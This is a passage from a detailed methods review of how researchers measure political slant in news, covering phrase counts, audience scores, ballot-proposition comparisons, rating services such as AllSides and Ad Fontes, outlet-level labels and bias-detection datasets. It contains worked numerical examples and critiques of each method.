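3. For each phrase *p*, they fitted a line across members of Congress, *f* = *a*ₚ + *b*ₚ*y*. Here *f* is the phrase's share of a member's uses of the 1,000 phrases, and *y* is George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote in the member's district or state.
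4. For each newspaper, they found the *y* that best fits its own phrase shares, which is Σ*b*ₚ(*f*ₚ − *a*ₚ) / Σ*b*ₚ².

A phrase that members use equally often whatever their politics has a *b* of zero and drops out of the last formula.

Suppose the formula uses only two phrases, "death tax" and "estate tax", and the share of a member's uses that are "death tax" always equals Bush's share of the vote in the member's district. A member whose district gave Bush 60 percent would use "death tax" 60 percent of the time. For "death tax", *a* is then 0 and *b* is 1, and for "estate tax", *a* is 1 and *b* is −1. *The Washington Post* used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", so "death tax" is about 7 percent of its uses and *y* is 0.07. *The Washington Times* used "estate tax" 1.3 times as often, which gives 0.43. The order is right, since the *Times* is the more conservative paper, but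 both papers look like members from districts that Bush lost. A *y* of 0.5 isn't neutral here, because "estate tax" is also the ordinary name of the tax, and a reporter who uses it out of habit moves the paper to the left.

Gentzkow and Shapiro write that their index can be used to compare newspapers with each other but not with "true" or "unbiased" reporting. Puglisi and Snyder give one reason why counting phrases doesn't identify a neutral point. Republicans controlled Congress at the time, so even a neutral newspaper would have had more cause to quote them and discuss their proposals.

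The individual scores are also noisy. When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied the formula to members of Congress, the results correlated at 0.61 with the members' actual *y*. They conclude that about 63 percent of the variation between newspapers is probably noise. The newspapers' scores correlated at 0.40 with readers' ratings on a media website. The *Chicago Defender* scored more than 13 standard deviations from the average, largely because it often used "African American", a phrase that strongly predicts liberal politics in Congress. The researchers excluded it. A paper that writes about Black Americans will naturally use the phrase a lot, so the score was clearly an error, and there may be smaller errors in the scores of the remaining papers.

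Nyhan still considers the phrase method a better starting point than citations. Groseclose argued that the two methods agree, which would suggest that the objections to his citation method matter little in practice. The two teams had only six outlets in common, too few to settle the matter, and the correlation between their scores was only 0.36. It rises to 0.94 without *The Wall Street Journal*, whose phrase counts Groseclose thought might include opinion pieces. Nyhan found that it falls to −0.90 if *The Washington Times* is left out instead.

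### Inferring slant from the audience

Audience-based measures score a website by whether mostly liberals or mostly conservatives share links to it, without using the text. *Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking* (2020) describes a widely used scale of this kind, which Bakshy and colleagues built from Facebook data. It covers 500 websites and runs from −1, for sites that almost only liberals share, to +1, for sites that almost only conservatives share. In *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018) scored websites similarly, using registered Democrats and Republicans on Twitter.

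A score of 0 on such a scale means that the audience is evenly mixed, not that the source is neutral. Suppose 600 liberals and 400 conservatives use a platform, and all of them share the same unedited video of a debate in Congress. If the score is conservative sharers minus liberal sharers, divided by the total, the video gets −0.2. Researchers can correct for the size of the groups, but differences in habits are harder to remove. *Network structure and patterns of information diversity on Twitter* (2016) gives a score of about −0.29 to C-SPAN, a channel that mostly shows Congress without commentary. The paper's explanation is that liberals are more likely to come across mainstream news, so an unbiased source needn't score zero.

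People also share things for different reasons. *Partisan Sharing* (2014) acknowledges that someone who shares an article from a hostile outlet may be making fun of it. The people who supply the data can also be unusual. *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), by the team behind the Facebook scale, reports that only 25 percent of active American adult users stated an identifiable ideology in their profiles. It defends using this group on the grounds that politically active people are worth studying, and warns against applying the data to the whole public.

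A more basic objection is that audience patterns may have little to do with slant, as Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026) note in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*. When two outlets with different politics publish an identical news agency story, an audience-based measure can give the two copies different scores.

These measures tend to rank outlets much as other methods do. Braghieri and colleagues trained a language model on experts' ratings of articles, and the outlet averages correlated at 0.87 with the Facebook scale. *The Shapes of the Fourth Estate During the Pandemic* (2023) reports high correlations between Twitter audience scores and ratings from surveys, crowds and experts. These results are good evidence for the ranking but no evidence for where zero should be, because adding 0.3 to every score on a scale would leave its correlations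 unchanged.

### How opposite slants add up to zero

Puglisi and Snyder compared newspapers with voters directly, using ballot propositions. Many US states hold votes on propositions, such as a rise in the minimum wage, and newspapers' editorial boards recommend voting for or against them. If a newspaper backs the liberal side and the conservative side wins, the newspaper is to the left of the state's median voter on that question. To score each newspaper, Puglisi and Snyder subtracted the number of times it disagreed with the majority in a liberal direction from the number of times it did so in a conservative direction, then divided by its total number of disagreements. A score of +1 means that all its disagreements were conservative, and −1 means that all were liberal.

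Puglisi and Snyder's data covered 1996 to 2012. Across 3,516 disagreements, the average was 0.01, with a standard error of 0.07, so newspapers as a whole were almost exactly balanced around the median voters of their states. Groseclose and Milyo's result was very different, but they studied a few national outlets, including television, while Puglisi and Snyder studied a large number of newspapers. A newspaper at the median of a liberal state could also be well to the left of the median voter nationally.

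Recommendations come from the opinion pages, so Puglisi and Snyder used partisan phrases and scandal coverage to compare each newspaper's news and opinion sections. The two sections scored nearly the same on average, and they conclude that the news pages are balanced too. This conclusion assumes that a phrase indicates the same slant in both sections, but it may mean something different in a news report than in an editorial.

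The balance disappears when the propositions are sorted by issue. Voters took the conservative side on 68 percent of the gay rights propositions, while newspapers endorsed it 3 percent of the time. On the minimum wage, voters took the conservative side on 14 percent and newspapers endorsed it almost 78 percent of the time. The scores were −0.99 for gay rights, −0.86 for immigration and −0.72 for crime, but +0.75 for the environment, +0.76 for labour and +1.00 for the minimum wage. Newspapers were thus to the left of voters on many social issues and to the right on many economic ones, though taxes were an exception at −0.60.

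This can produce a false zero. Suppose a newspaper disagrees with its state's voters on 20 propositions, ten on gay rights, where it always takes the liberal side, and ten on the minimum wage, where it always takes the conservative side. Its score is (10 − 10) / 20 = 0, the same as that of a paper whose disagreements follow no pattern. If 15 of the propositions had concerned gay rights and five the minimum wage, the score would be (5 − 15) / 20 = −0.5, although the paper's views would be the same. A detector that averages an outlet's articles has the same weakness.

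Mullainathan and Shleifer's squared measure of bias keeps opposite slants from cancelling out, since slants of −1 and +1 then average to 1 instead of 0. Publishing a separate score for each issue also works, and gives readers more information.

Averaging across outlets causes a similar problem. Groseclose and Milyo calculate that someone who watched *Special Report* and the ABC and NBC evening news every night would get a nearly perfectly balanced version of the news, only 0.4 points left of centre. But one of those programmes leaned right and two leaned left, and the viewer would still miss any fact that all three left out.

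### False balance

Equal treatment becomes false balance when the evidence for the two sides is unequal. If nine studies reach one conclusion and a tenth reaches the opposite, an article that interviews one author from each side gives the tenth study half the space. Readers could easily conclude that researchers are evenly divided.

Groseclose and Milyo imagine a newspaper that ran as many stories calling the economy good as calling it bad under President Clinton. They would consider this fair if the economy was average, but would judge the paper to have a conservative bias if the economy was better than average.

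A journalist can count as unbiased on Groseclose and Milyo's measure by making a similar mistake, as they explain in a footnote. Suppose most of the facts about free trade favour it, but liberals and moderates in Congress are convinced it is harmful and mostly mention its problems. A journalist who followed the facts would report more advantages than disadvantages, but would have to report more disadvantages, as the moderates do, to count as unbiased. Groseclose and Milyo regard this as a difference over the meaning of "bias" and consider both meanings useful.

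Balance isn't always appropriate in choosing sources either. Nyhan mentions news stories about racism that quote the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, without quoting an opposing group. Few editors would think such a story needed one, but a method that compares a news outlet's citations with those made by members of Congress could count the NAACP quote as evidence of liberal slant.

The invented budget report from earlier can be changed slightly to show why equal treatment is not always enough. Suppose the reporter had included the official estimate that two-thirds of the tax cut would go to households earning more than $250,000, then given the same space to a senator who said, without any figures, that most of the money would go to the middle class. A coder who checked only for equal treatment would mark the passage 0, but a coder who considered the evidence would say that the passage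 favours the senator. The estimate doesn't settle whether the tax cut is a good idea, though, and on that question giving each side a fair hearing is probably the best a reporter can do.

### Centrist is not the same as unbiased

Calling news "centrist" places it relative to some group of people at some time, while calling it "unbiased" judges how well it represents its subject. Gross and colleagues argue that Groseclose relies on a confusion between the two. He suggests in his title and marketing that the media distort the news, but his method measures how far the media are from the audience's opinions. Gross and colleagues compare this with hiring, where a workforce that doesn't mirror the population isn't proof of discrimination.

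Groseclose and Milyo were more careful in the original paper. They state that their definition of bias has nothing to do with honesty or accuracy, and invite readers who dislike the word to substitute "slant". Their example of accurate but slanted news is a *New York Times* story reporting that the tax authorities were auditing more of the working poor and fewer people with high incomes. They say that the story was entirely true, but that a liberal would be more likely to mention those facts. Their measure would therefore place the story to the left, though an editor could reasonably reply that it was important news.

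A centrist outlet can be biased, for example if it repeats a false belief that both parties share, and an outlet some way from the centre can be unbiased if the facts happen to favour one side for a while. As Nyhan puts it, "The center has no monopoly on truth". A rating firm's "Center" label describes an outlet's political position, though many readers will take it as praise.

This also affects coders. A coder who gives the original budget report a 0 might mean that a typical voter in the state would be comfortable with it, that it is about average for the state's newspapers, that it treats both parties equally, or that it reflects the evidence. The report quotes only supporters and omits the official estimate, so the last two are hard to defend, but the first two could well be true. The coding instructions should state which of these 0 stands for and, if it depends on voters, a legislature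 or a set of outlets, name the place and the year.

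## Choosing what to label

A coder can score a whole outlet, an article, or a sentence or phrase. The choice affects how much the labels cost and which kinds of slant they can measure.

Annotators can spot loaded wording in a single sentence, but not unequal coverage. To notice that a newspaper reports every tax rise in its state and ignores every tax cut, they have to go through weeks of its output and compare it with what happened or with what other papers covered. A rating of the whole paper, however, doesn't show where its loaded phrases occur.

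| Unit | Cost | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet | Low, since one rating can cover thousands of articles | Lasting habits, including which stories the outlet runs or ignores | Differences between its articles, writers and subjects |
| Article | High, since someone has to read each one | Uneven sourcing, emphasis and the overall direction of a story | Stories the outlet never ran, and missing facts the coder doesn't know about |
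| Sentence or phrase | Low per label, but an article can need dozens | Loaded words and exactly where they are | The balance of the whole article, missing facts and the choice of stories |

The time needed to label individual articles is a serious obstacle. Braghieri and colleagues employed two experts, who labeled 3,759 articles in about six months. At that pace, the pair would have needed about 140 years to label the roughly one million articles in the full dataset, so the researchers trained a language model to label the rest. The Dutch dataset *DpgMedia2019* (2019) has more than 100,000 articles with labels taken from their publishers, but readers judged only 776 individually.

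Sentences are a convenient unit to label if a project is only studying wording. *MBIC* (2021) labels 1,700 individual sentences from about 1,000 US articles, on the grounds that biased word choice rarely depends on anything outside the sentence.

### How three services rate outlets

Researchers who want outlet labels often take them from AllSides, Ad Fontes Media or Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC).

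AllSides combines several methods. In an editorial review, six to nine people from the left, centre and right look through an outlet's homepage, headlines, articles and photos, going back as far as six months. They discuss what they find, and each gives the outlet a number from −6 (left) to +6 (right). AllSides takes a weighted average and publishes it along with one of five labels:

- Left, from −6.00 to −3.00
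- Lean Left, from −2.99 to −1.00
- Center, from −0.99 to +0.99
- Lean Right, from +1.00 to +2.99
- Right, from +3.00 to +6.00

AllSides also runs blind surveys, in which ordinary Americans rate headlines and articles with the branding removed. It averages the answers within each political group and then across the groups, so a large turnout of conservatives, for example, shouldn't shift the result by itself. Users can also vote on a rating, but their votes can only prompt a new review.

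AllSides' *Media Bias* page lists more than 2,400 rated sources, and some initial ratings come from a single reviewer. AllSides publishes a confidence level with each rating, so a researcher could drop the ratings with the lowest confidence.

The methods sometimes give different results. In a December 2024 survey of 761 people, *WIRED* scored −0.31, which is Center. Two panels then rated it Left, and AllSides settled on −4.07. *WIRED* is mainly a technology magazine, but the panels concentrated on its political coverage, which may explain part of the gap. The Associated Press scored −3.72 in one blind survey and −2.03 in another two months later, enough to move it from Left to Lean Left. AllSides also reports a survey score of 6.49 for Breitbart, which is outside the published scale. The surveys may therefore use a wider scale than the panels, in which case the two sets of scores aren't directly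 comparable.

Ad Fontes builds its outlet ratings from ratings of individual articles. According to *Multi-Analyst Content Analysis White Paper*, by its founder Vanessa Otero (2021), at least three analysts rate each article, one each from the left, the centre and the right. They score it separately on a scale from −42 to +42, compare results, and discuss any large differences. Ad Fontes averages their scores. The scale has seven categories of 12 points each, tied to the positions of current American politicians. For example, the positions of the Democratic Party's leaders mark the line between "skews left" and "hyper-partisan left". A score near 0 can mean that an article takes no position, covers the competing positions fairly, or argues for a centrist one.

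Ad Fontes scores an outlet only after rating at least 15 of its articles, or three episodes for a television show or podcast. It picks articles mainly for their prominence, includes opinion pieces, and gives extreme articles extra weight. Suppose a newspaper has twelve news reports rated 0 and three columns rated −20. The plain average is −4, which is in the middle category. If each column counted three times as much as a report, the score would be −180/21, or about −8.6, which is in the "skews left" category. Ad Fontes keeps its weights secret, so nobody outside it can do this calculation for a real newspaper. Otero says that *The New York Times* skews left and *The Wall Street Journal* skews right largely because of their opinion sections.

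MBFC mainly assesses the quality of news sources, but it also rates their politics. According to Hernandes (2024), in *LLMs Left, right, and center*, it examines an outlet's positions on 16 subjects, such as abortion, taxes and voter ID laws, and its ratings fit a seven-step scale from far left to far right. It has published over 11,000 ratings. How many people contribute to each is less clear than at the other two services. MBFC's review of one of its competitors, Van Zandt's *Ad Fontes Media* (2018), carries a single name. (It rates Ad Fontes "Least Biased".)

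### How far the ratings agree

There seems to be no good study of how closely the three services agree. Hernandes points out that all three put *The New York Times* somewhat left of centre, but agreement on one newspaper doesn't show how closely they agree on others.

*Structuring Quantitative Image Analysis with Object Prominence* (2024) comes closest to comparing the rating services. Its researchers scored eight outlets by hand and compared the results with ratings they retrieved in July 2026. The correlation was 0.95 with Ad Fontes and 0.92 with MBFC, which had no numerical score for one outlet. Since both services closely match the same hand-made scores, they must roughly match each other. But the list included outlets as far apart as *Esquire*, which MBFC rates Left, and Fox News, and almost any sensible method would put those two in the same order. AllSides wasn't part of the comparison.

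Agreement with other kinds of measure can be much weaker. *Are There Echo Chambers in the US News Ecosystem?* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.454 between AllSides ratings and text-based outlet scores from 2005. Some of those outlets may have changed since then.

Two services' ratings can be highly correlated even if the services put different outlets in the centre, and researchers then add their own cut-offs. *Analyzing Political Bias and Unfairness in News Articles* (2020) counts outlets that Ad Fontes places in "skews left" or "skews right" as neutral, so *The New York Times* would be neutral in that dataset.

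### Giving every article its outlet's label

The easiest way to label a million articles is to give each one the rating of the outlet that published it, which computer scientists call distant supervision. This can mislabel articles when an outlet's slant varies from one article to another. For example, a report on road repairs receives the same rating as the rest of the outlet's articles, even if that rating depends heavily on its columnists.

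*Empirical Evaluation of Three Common Assumptions in Building Political Media Bias Datasets* (Ganguly, Kulshrestha and colleagues, 2020) tests the assumptions that labelers' politics don't affect their labels, that articles share their outlet's leaning, and that an outlet leans the same way on every topic. The researchers labeled 460 articles on gun policy and immigration by averaging five crowd workers' scores for each. More than half of the articles had a different label (liberal, neutral or conservative) from their outlet. The researchers warn that all three assumptions may fail even in a small dataset. On the third assumption, the survey *Mining the online infosphere* (2021) cites evidence that ABC News and CNN leaned strongly liberal on guns but conservative on immigration.

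Park, Mergerson and colleagues (2023), in *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies*, got a very different result. Coders trained in journalism labelled political articles from February 2018 without seeing the outlet's name. The article's label matched the outlet's in 631 of 662 cases, or 95 percent. Park and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from using experts and covering a wider range of political topics.

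Their design probably matters at least as much. They dropped 104 articles that the coders found neutral, and the 662 also exclude articles from CNN and NPR, which they classed as centrist. The match rate therefore measures only whether a partisan outlet's partisan articles favour its own side, and they usually do. If all the neutral articles came from partisan outlets and counted as mismatches, the rate would fall to about 82 percent. The sample also drew heavily on strongly partisan sites such as Breitbart and Palmer Report. Even so, five of the twelve articles from the Drudge Report, a conservative site that mostly links to other people's stories, were liberal.

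Outlet labels were far less accurate. When Park and colleagues compared the credibility labels of articles with those of their outlets, the two matched only 51 percent of the time.

The best evidence on how much of the variation in article slant lies between outlets comes from Braghieri and colleagues, who covered about 100 US outlets in 2019. Ordinary rating errors would make outlets look less important than they are. To correct for this, the researchers used two expert ratings of each article. If the ratings are *r*₁ = *s* + *e*₁ and *r*₂ = *s* + *e*₂, where *s* is the article's slant and the errors *e* are independent, then the covariance of *r*₁ and *r*₂ equals the variance of *s*.

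Differences between outlets accounted for 30 percent of the variation in slant, and differences between articles from the same outlet accounted for the other 70 percent. *The New York Times* and Fox News differed by an average of 0.88 points on a scale from −3 to +3, but at least half of each outlet's articles were neutral or leaned the other way. Part of the reason is that outlets publish both news and opinion. Scores were at least 2 points from the centre for 43 percent of opinion pieces, compared with 2 percent of other articles.

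Whether a study scores articles or outlets affects its findings. Braghieri and colleagues compared the average slant of the news that registered Republicans and Democrats clicked on through Facebook, using an index that runs from −1 to 1. The gap between the parties was 0.16 with article scores but only 0.10 when every article got its outlet's average. The outlet averages gave a smaller gap because people from the two parties often choose different articles from the same outlet.

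### Learning the outlet instead of the slant

Outlet labels can also let a detector score well without learning anything about slant. If every article from one site is labelled "right", the detector can classify those articles correctly by recognising the site's style. This fails on sites the detector has never seen, so researchers test for it by keeping some outlets out of the training data and using their articles for the test.

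Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020), in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, ran this test on 34,737 articles from 73 outlets, with left, centre and right labels from AllSides. They tested on the same 1,200 articles, 100 from each of 12 outlets, with and without other articles from those outlets in the training data.

| What the detector used | Accuracy on the test articles (%) |
|---|---|
| Article text, test outlets included in training | 79.83 |
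| Article text, test outlets held out | 36.75 |
| The same, trained to ignore the outlet (adversarial) | 46.22 |
| The same, trained on triplets | 51.41 |
| Twitter followers' profiles only, without the article | 62.69 |
| Triplets plus followers' profiles | 72.00 |
| The most common label every time | 41.67 |

The detector was BERT, a language model in wide use at the time. When Baly and colleagues tested it on outlets that were not in its training data, it did worse than a program that gave every article the same label. They also trained BERT to identify an article's outlet, and it was right 80 percent of the time, even though they had removed author and outlet names from the text.

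One of the two remedies they tried was an adversarial method, which minimises Σ*L*ᵧ − *λ*Σ*L*ₘ. Here *L*ᵧ is the error in predicting the political label, *L*ₘ is the error in predicting the outlet, and *λ* is the weight given to the outlet error (0.7 worked best). Because of the minus sign, this total falls when the outlet is harder to predict from the model's representation of an article.

The other remedy uses sets of three articles. One is the anchor, *a*. The positive example, *p*, has the same political label but comes from another outlet, and the negative example, *n*, has a different label but comes from the anchor's own outlet. The loss is

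max(*D*(*a*, *p*) − *D*(*a*, *n*) + *ε*, 0)

where *D* is the distance between the model's representations of two articles and *ε* is a small margin. Suppose the anchor is 5 units from *p* and 3 from *n*, and *ε* is 1. The loss is then 3. If training brings *p* to a distance of 2 and pushes *n* out to 4, the loss is 0. Articles end up grouped by politics, whoever published them.

Both remedies helped, but 51 percent accuracy is still poor for a choice among three labels. The followers' profiles raised accuracy much more. But they describe the outlet's audience and are the same for all its articles, so they can't help a detector distinguish between those articles.

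The labels may be the deeper problem. Only 1,080 of the articles, or 3.11 percent, had a label that differed from their outlet's. Baly and colleagues took this as a sign that labeling articles by outlet generally works, and *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) relies on the figure to justify doing so. But the figure is hard to reconcile with the 70 percent of variation that Braghieri and colleagues found within outlets. A likely explanation is that AllSides didn't judge most of the articles separately. Baly and colleagues cite its published rating methods as the source of their labels, and those methods are for outlets and writers. If most articles inherited such a rating, the 3.11 percent is weak evidence of how often articles differ from their outlets.

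The test set is further evidence of this. Its most common label covers exactly 500 of the 1,200 articles (41.67 percent), or five whole outlets. A test like this mostly measures whether a detector can classify 12 outlets. The shortage of exceptions also limits the triplet method, because every triplet needs two differently labeled articles from the same outlet. Baly and colleagues drew 35,017 triplets, so they must have reused the same few exceptions many times.

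In a 2019 competition to detect extremely partisan news, the organisers supplied 754,000 articles labelled by outlet and 1,273 that people had labelled individually. According to Baly and colleagues, all the top systems did best when trained only on the individually labelled articles.

Later projects have mostly tried to get better labels. *BiasLab* (2025) has people rate whole articles, on the grounds that outlet labels don't capture how readers see bias within an article. Braghieri and colleagues showed their experts only each article's title and cleaned text, and masked the outlet's name in the model's input. They held out individual articles for testing, not whole outlets, so the model could still have learned to recognize outlets, but their results allow a rough check. A model that knew only each outlet's average slant would correlate with the true slant of articles at √0.30, or about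 0.55, and a little less with the experts' imperfect ratings. Their model's correlation with those ratings was 0.76, so it must have learned more than how to identify the outlet.

Language models make outlet recognition easier because they are trained on a lot of text about news outlets. When Hernandes gave GPT-4 only web addresses, its ratings correlated at 0.89 with MBFC's, although it gave no rating for about two-thirds of the sites. A model that recognises an outlet from its style could use the same information even with the name removed.

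### Three reports of one event

BASIL, the dataset that marks informational bias as well as loaded wording, avoids some of the limits of single articles by grouping them in threes. Fan, White and colleagues (*In Plain Sight*, 2019) chose 100 events from 2010 to 2019 and took one report of each from Fox News, *The New York Times* and *HuffPost*. Two annotators read each set without knowing which outlet had published which report. They marked spans of text that could change a reader's feelings about one of the main people or groups in the story, and noted the target and whether the effect was positive or negative. They then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels.

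Fan and colleagues marked 1,727 spans in 7,984 sentences. Of these, 478 were loaded wording and 1,249 concerned the choice of facts, so a project that looked only for loaded wording would have missed 72 percent of them. Nearly half of the spans about choice of facts were inside quotations. One example comes from a Fox News article about Democratic presidential candidates who wanted the government to release the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. The article mentioned that several of the candidates were also using petitions to collect supporters' email addresses. Fan and colleagues point out that the same detail would be harmless in an article about campaigning.

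The annotators also ranked the three articles in each set from left to right. In 17 of the 100 sets, they placed Fox News further left than expected, *HuffPost* further right, or both. Outlet labels would have given the wrong order for those sets, even though the outlets have clearly different politics.

The annotators had difficulty agreeing on which spans to mark. Before discussion, their overlap was 0.34 for informational spans and 0.14 for loaded wording, where 1 means identical spans. They often disagreed about whether a detail was useful background or an attempt to sway the reader. To decide, they checked the other two reports and usually treated the detail as relevant if another outlet had included it.

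The same comparison can reveal omissions, because the other reports give the coder a rough list of what a reporter could have included. If two other papers print the official estimate that the invented budget report left out, its absence becomes obvious. *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (2024) uses this idea for automated detection, and Ad Fontes often rates articles from the same day together so that its analysts can consider omissions.

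Other reports on the same event can also help detectors find informational bias, but so far only a little. *Context in Informational Bias Detection* (2020) gave a model access to such reports and tested it on BASIL. Its F1 score on centrist articles rose from 42.7 to 45.5 out of 100. F1 combines the share of biased sentences that a model finds with the share of its flagged sentences that are actually biased.

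The comparison misses any fact that all three outlets leave out. A reporter who uncovers something important that the others missed may appear to have added an irrelevant detail. BASIL also includes only events that all three outlets covered, so it can't show that one of them ignored an event. To find that out, researchers need a list of events that doesn't depend on the outlet they are studying. Of the 123 datasets that Spinde and colleagues found, only one was specifically about selection bias.

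## Choosing between categories and degrees

Once researchers have chosen a unit, they have to decide which answers coders can give. The table compares six formats, with sample answers from one coder who thinks the invented budget report mildly favours Republicans.

| Format | Sample answer | Assumption about spacing | Assumption about dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased or not | Biased | None beyond a single boundary | Every kind and direction of bias belongs together |
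| Left, centre or right | Right | None, unless someone turns the boxes into numbers | One line from left to right |
| Five- or seven-point scale | +1 on a scale from −3 to +3 | Steps are equal, if anyone averages the answers | One line |
| Continuous score | 58 on a scale from 0 to 100 | Every point is worth the same, and coders can tell 58 from 60 | One line |
| Separate rating for each party | Somewhat positive to Republicans, neutral to Democrats | Steps are equal on both scales, if anyone averages the answers | Two lines, until someone combines them |
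| The more slanted of two texts | More right-leaning than a news agency's report of the vote | None from the coder, since a formula works out the distances later | One line on which every text has a place |

### Rating each party separately

Budak, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Fair and Balanced?*, asked people how an article treated each party and used a formula to work out the slant. They started with 803,146 articles published in 2013 by 13 leading news outlets and two political blogs, Daily Kos on the left and Breitbart on the right. A classifier identified about 115,000 articles on US politics. The researchers then selected up to two of these per outlet per day, favouring the ones with more readers, for a total of 10,502.

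They recruited 749 judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The judges had to pass a test of political knowledge, and none could rate more than 100 articles. For each article, they chose a topic, marked it as news or opinion, and said whether it was generally positive, neutral or negative towards members of the Democratic Party. They answered the same question about Republicans, and the order of the two questions varied. Each question had five possible answers, from "very positive" to "very negative".

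An article's score is (*D* + *R*) / 2. *D* runs from −1 for "very positive" toward Democrats, through 0 for "neutral", to +1 for "very negative", in steps of 0.5. *R* reverses the scale for Republicans, from −1 for "very negative" to +1 for "very positive". Articles that score below 0 lean left, and those that score above 0 lean right. An article that is somewhat negative toward Democrats and neutral toward Republicans gets (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25. One that is very negative toward both gets (1 − 1) / 2 = 0, the same as an article that is neutral toward both.

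The budget report names no party, so a strict judge would answer "neutral" for both parties, which gives 0. A judge who knows that Republicans wrote the budget and notices "long-overdue relief" might answer "somewhat positive" for Republicans, which gives 0.25. Another might think the loss of school money makes Republicans look bad and answer "somewhat negative", which gives −0.25. A judge who noticed both details would probably answer "neutral", because judges can give only one answer for each party.

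### What the party ratings showed

The outlets fell in a familiar order, from Daily Kos at −0.24 to Breitbart at 0.17, but their scores were close together. *The New York Times* averaged −0.05 and Fox News 0.11, a smaller gap than the one between a neutral article and one that is somewhat negative to Democrats.

Budak and colleagues found that most news reports were neutral. In *The New York Times*, about 70 percent were neutral, 20 percent leaned left and 10 percent leaned right. Opinion pieces were more slanted. At Fox News, their average slant score was 0.28, compared with 0.03 for news reports. Nearly all the outlets were negative, on average, about both parties. Conservative outlets treated Republicans about the same way as centrist outlets did but criticised Democrats more, and liberal outlets did the reverse. The researchers could see this only because they had kept a separate rating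 for each party, since the combined scores would have looked the same if the outlets had praised their own side instead.

Fox News was to the right of *The New York Times* on all 14 named topics, though often only slightly. On civil rights, for example, the scores were 0.07 and −0.01. The two outlets also divided their coverage among topics similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Across all the outlets, scandals were the only topics where an outlet's slant clearly predicted the amount of coverage. Democratic scandals made up almost 10 percent of political articles at Fox News and 4 percent at *The New York Times*, while Republican scandals made up 1.5 percent at Fox News and 4 percent at the *Times*.

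The researchers also tested whether an outlet's reputation affects ratings. They randomly assigned some judges to see the outlet's name and others to see only the title and text, and gave each article to one judge from each group. Ratings were similar with and without the name, and the two judges agreed 81 percent of the time. To be cautious, the researchers based their main results only on ratings from judges who didn't see the name.

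The 81 percent agreement is reassuring, but it reflects both ordinary disagreement and any effect of seeing the name, so Budak and colleagues call it a lower bound on agreement. Two judges who answer "neutral" most of the time will also often agree by chance, which makes the figure look better than it is. Because only one judge per article didn't see the name, the scores are much better evidence about outlets than about single articles.

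### Are the steps equal?

The formula counts "very negative" as exactly twice as far from neutral as "somewhat negative". The judges never said that it was.

Suppose one newspaper runs two articles that are somewhat negative to Democrats and neutral to Republicans. Each scores 0.25, so the newspaper's average is 0.25. Another newspaper runs one article that is very negative to Democrats and neutral to Republicans, and one that is neutral to both. These score 0.5 and 0, so its average is also 0.25. With the same answers from the judges, if "very negative" counted as 1.5 instead of 1, the second newspaper would average about 0.38 and look more slanted than the first. If it counted as 0.75, the second newspaper would average about 0.19 and look less slanted.

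A finer scale doesn't guarantee more precise scores, because people and language models may not use all of it. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked several models to score political texts from 1 to 9. The scores clustered on a few numbers, which differed between models. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, gave most campaign advertisements either 1 or 8 for negativity. On scales from 0 to 100, models often pick multiples of 5 or 10, so a score of 65 may mean little more than "somewhat right of centre".

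### One dimension or several

On a single left-right scale, different signs of slant can offset each other. Braghieri and colleagues told their experts to consider partisan language, closeness to either party's position, and emphasis on issues that matter to either party's supporters, then give one overall rating from 1 to 7. An article that uses conservative terms but emphasizes an issue important to Democrats could get the same middle rating as an article with no slant.

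Asking about parties avoids having to define left and right, but it misses some slant. As Budak and colleagues acknowledge, an article can argue for a liberal or conservative position without favouring a party. This may partly explain why Braghieri and colleagues found a larger gap between *The New York Times* and Fox News. Converted to a scale from −1 to +1, their gap is about 0.29, nearly twice the 0.16 that Budak and colleagues found. But the studies also covered different years and used different kinds of coders, so it isn't clear how much of the difference is due to the question.

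Neither format separates issues, so an outlet's opposite slants on, say, gay rights and the minimum wage can cancel out. A project could ask about economic and social issues separately, but each extra question takes time, and many articles will contain nothing relevant to it.

*BiasLab* uses a broader version of the party question. Its coders rated the tone of 300 articles towards each party "and its principles", on five-point scales. An article that attacks tax cuts could therefore be rated as negative towards Republicans even if it never mentions the party. Two coders rated each article, mainly from three extracts (the title and opening, a middle paragraph and the ending), but they could open the full text. They also got a short description of the event and a summary of each party's views to help them notice omissions.

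Coders then gave reasons for their ratings. They could choose charged language, opinion presented as fact, favourable or unfavourable treatment of political principles, neglect of one side, weak sourcing, poor evidence, or "neutral and factual". They also highlighted the words that had influenced them, such as "Hollywood elites" in an article about a protest event against President Trump. Researchers can use these reasons to check whether two coders who both answered "right" had noticed the same thing. For the budget report, one might choose charged language and the other neglect of one side. The reasons were hard to predict automatically, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies found only 15 to 36 percent of the articles for which coders had given a particular type of reason.

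*BiasLab* turned the ratings into left, centre or right labels and compared them with the outlets' known leanings:

| Result | Articles |
|---|---|
| Same label as the outlet | 144 |
| Centre, although the outlet was partisan | 72 |
| Opposite label to the outlet | 54 |
| One coder chose left and the other right | 30 |

*BiasLab* describes the first 270 articles as cases where the coders agreed, but some are probably disagreements, because its rules count one "centre" and one "right" as "right". *BiasLab* justifies this by saying that "centre" often meant a coder was unsure, and that at least one coder overused it. That may be true, but the rule makes the articles look more partisan than the coders' answers do.

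The labels matched the outlet's leaning for 56 percent of articles from left-leaning outlets and 44 percent from right-leaning ones. *BiasLab* suggests that readers often miss subtle right-leaning slant, although the articles from right-leaning outlets may have been less slanted. GPT-4o matched the outlet more often than people did, by 59 percent to 48, but this doesn't show that it was better at judging slant. People answered "centre" more often, and every such answer counted as a mismatch because the sample had no centrist outlets.

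### The case for categories

Categories are easier to apply. A project can write a rule and several examples for each of three categories, which it could hardly do for each of 100 points. Coders can answer quickly unless an article is near a boundary. They may also leave the extra points on a long scale unused, as the bunched scores suggest. Even Braghieri and colleagues, who wanted fine distinctions, merged the most extreme scores on each side with the adjacent ones because so few articles received them.

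Categories are also easier to explain. Most readers will understand "leans right", but they need to know the scale to interpret "0.11", and the two decimal places suggest more precision than the coders probably had.

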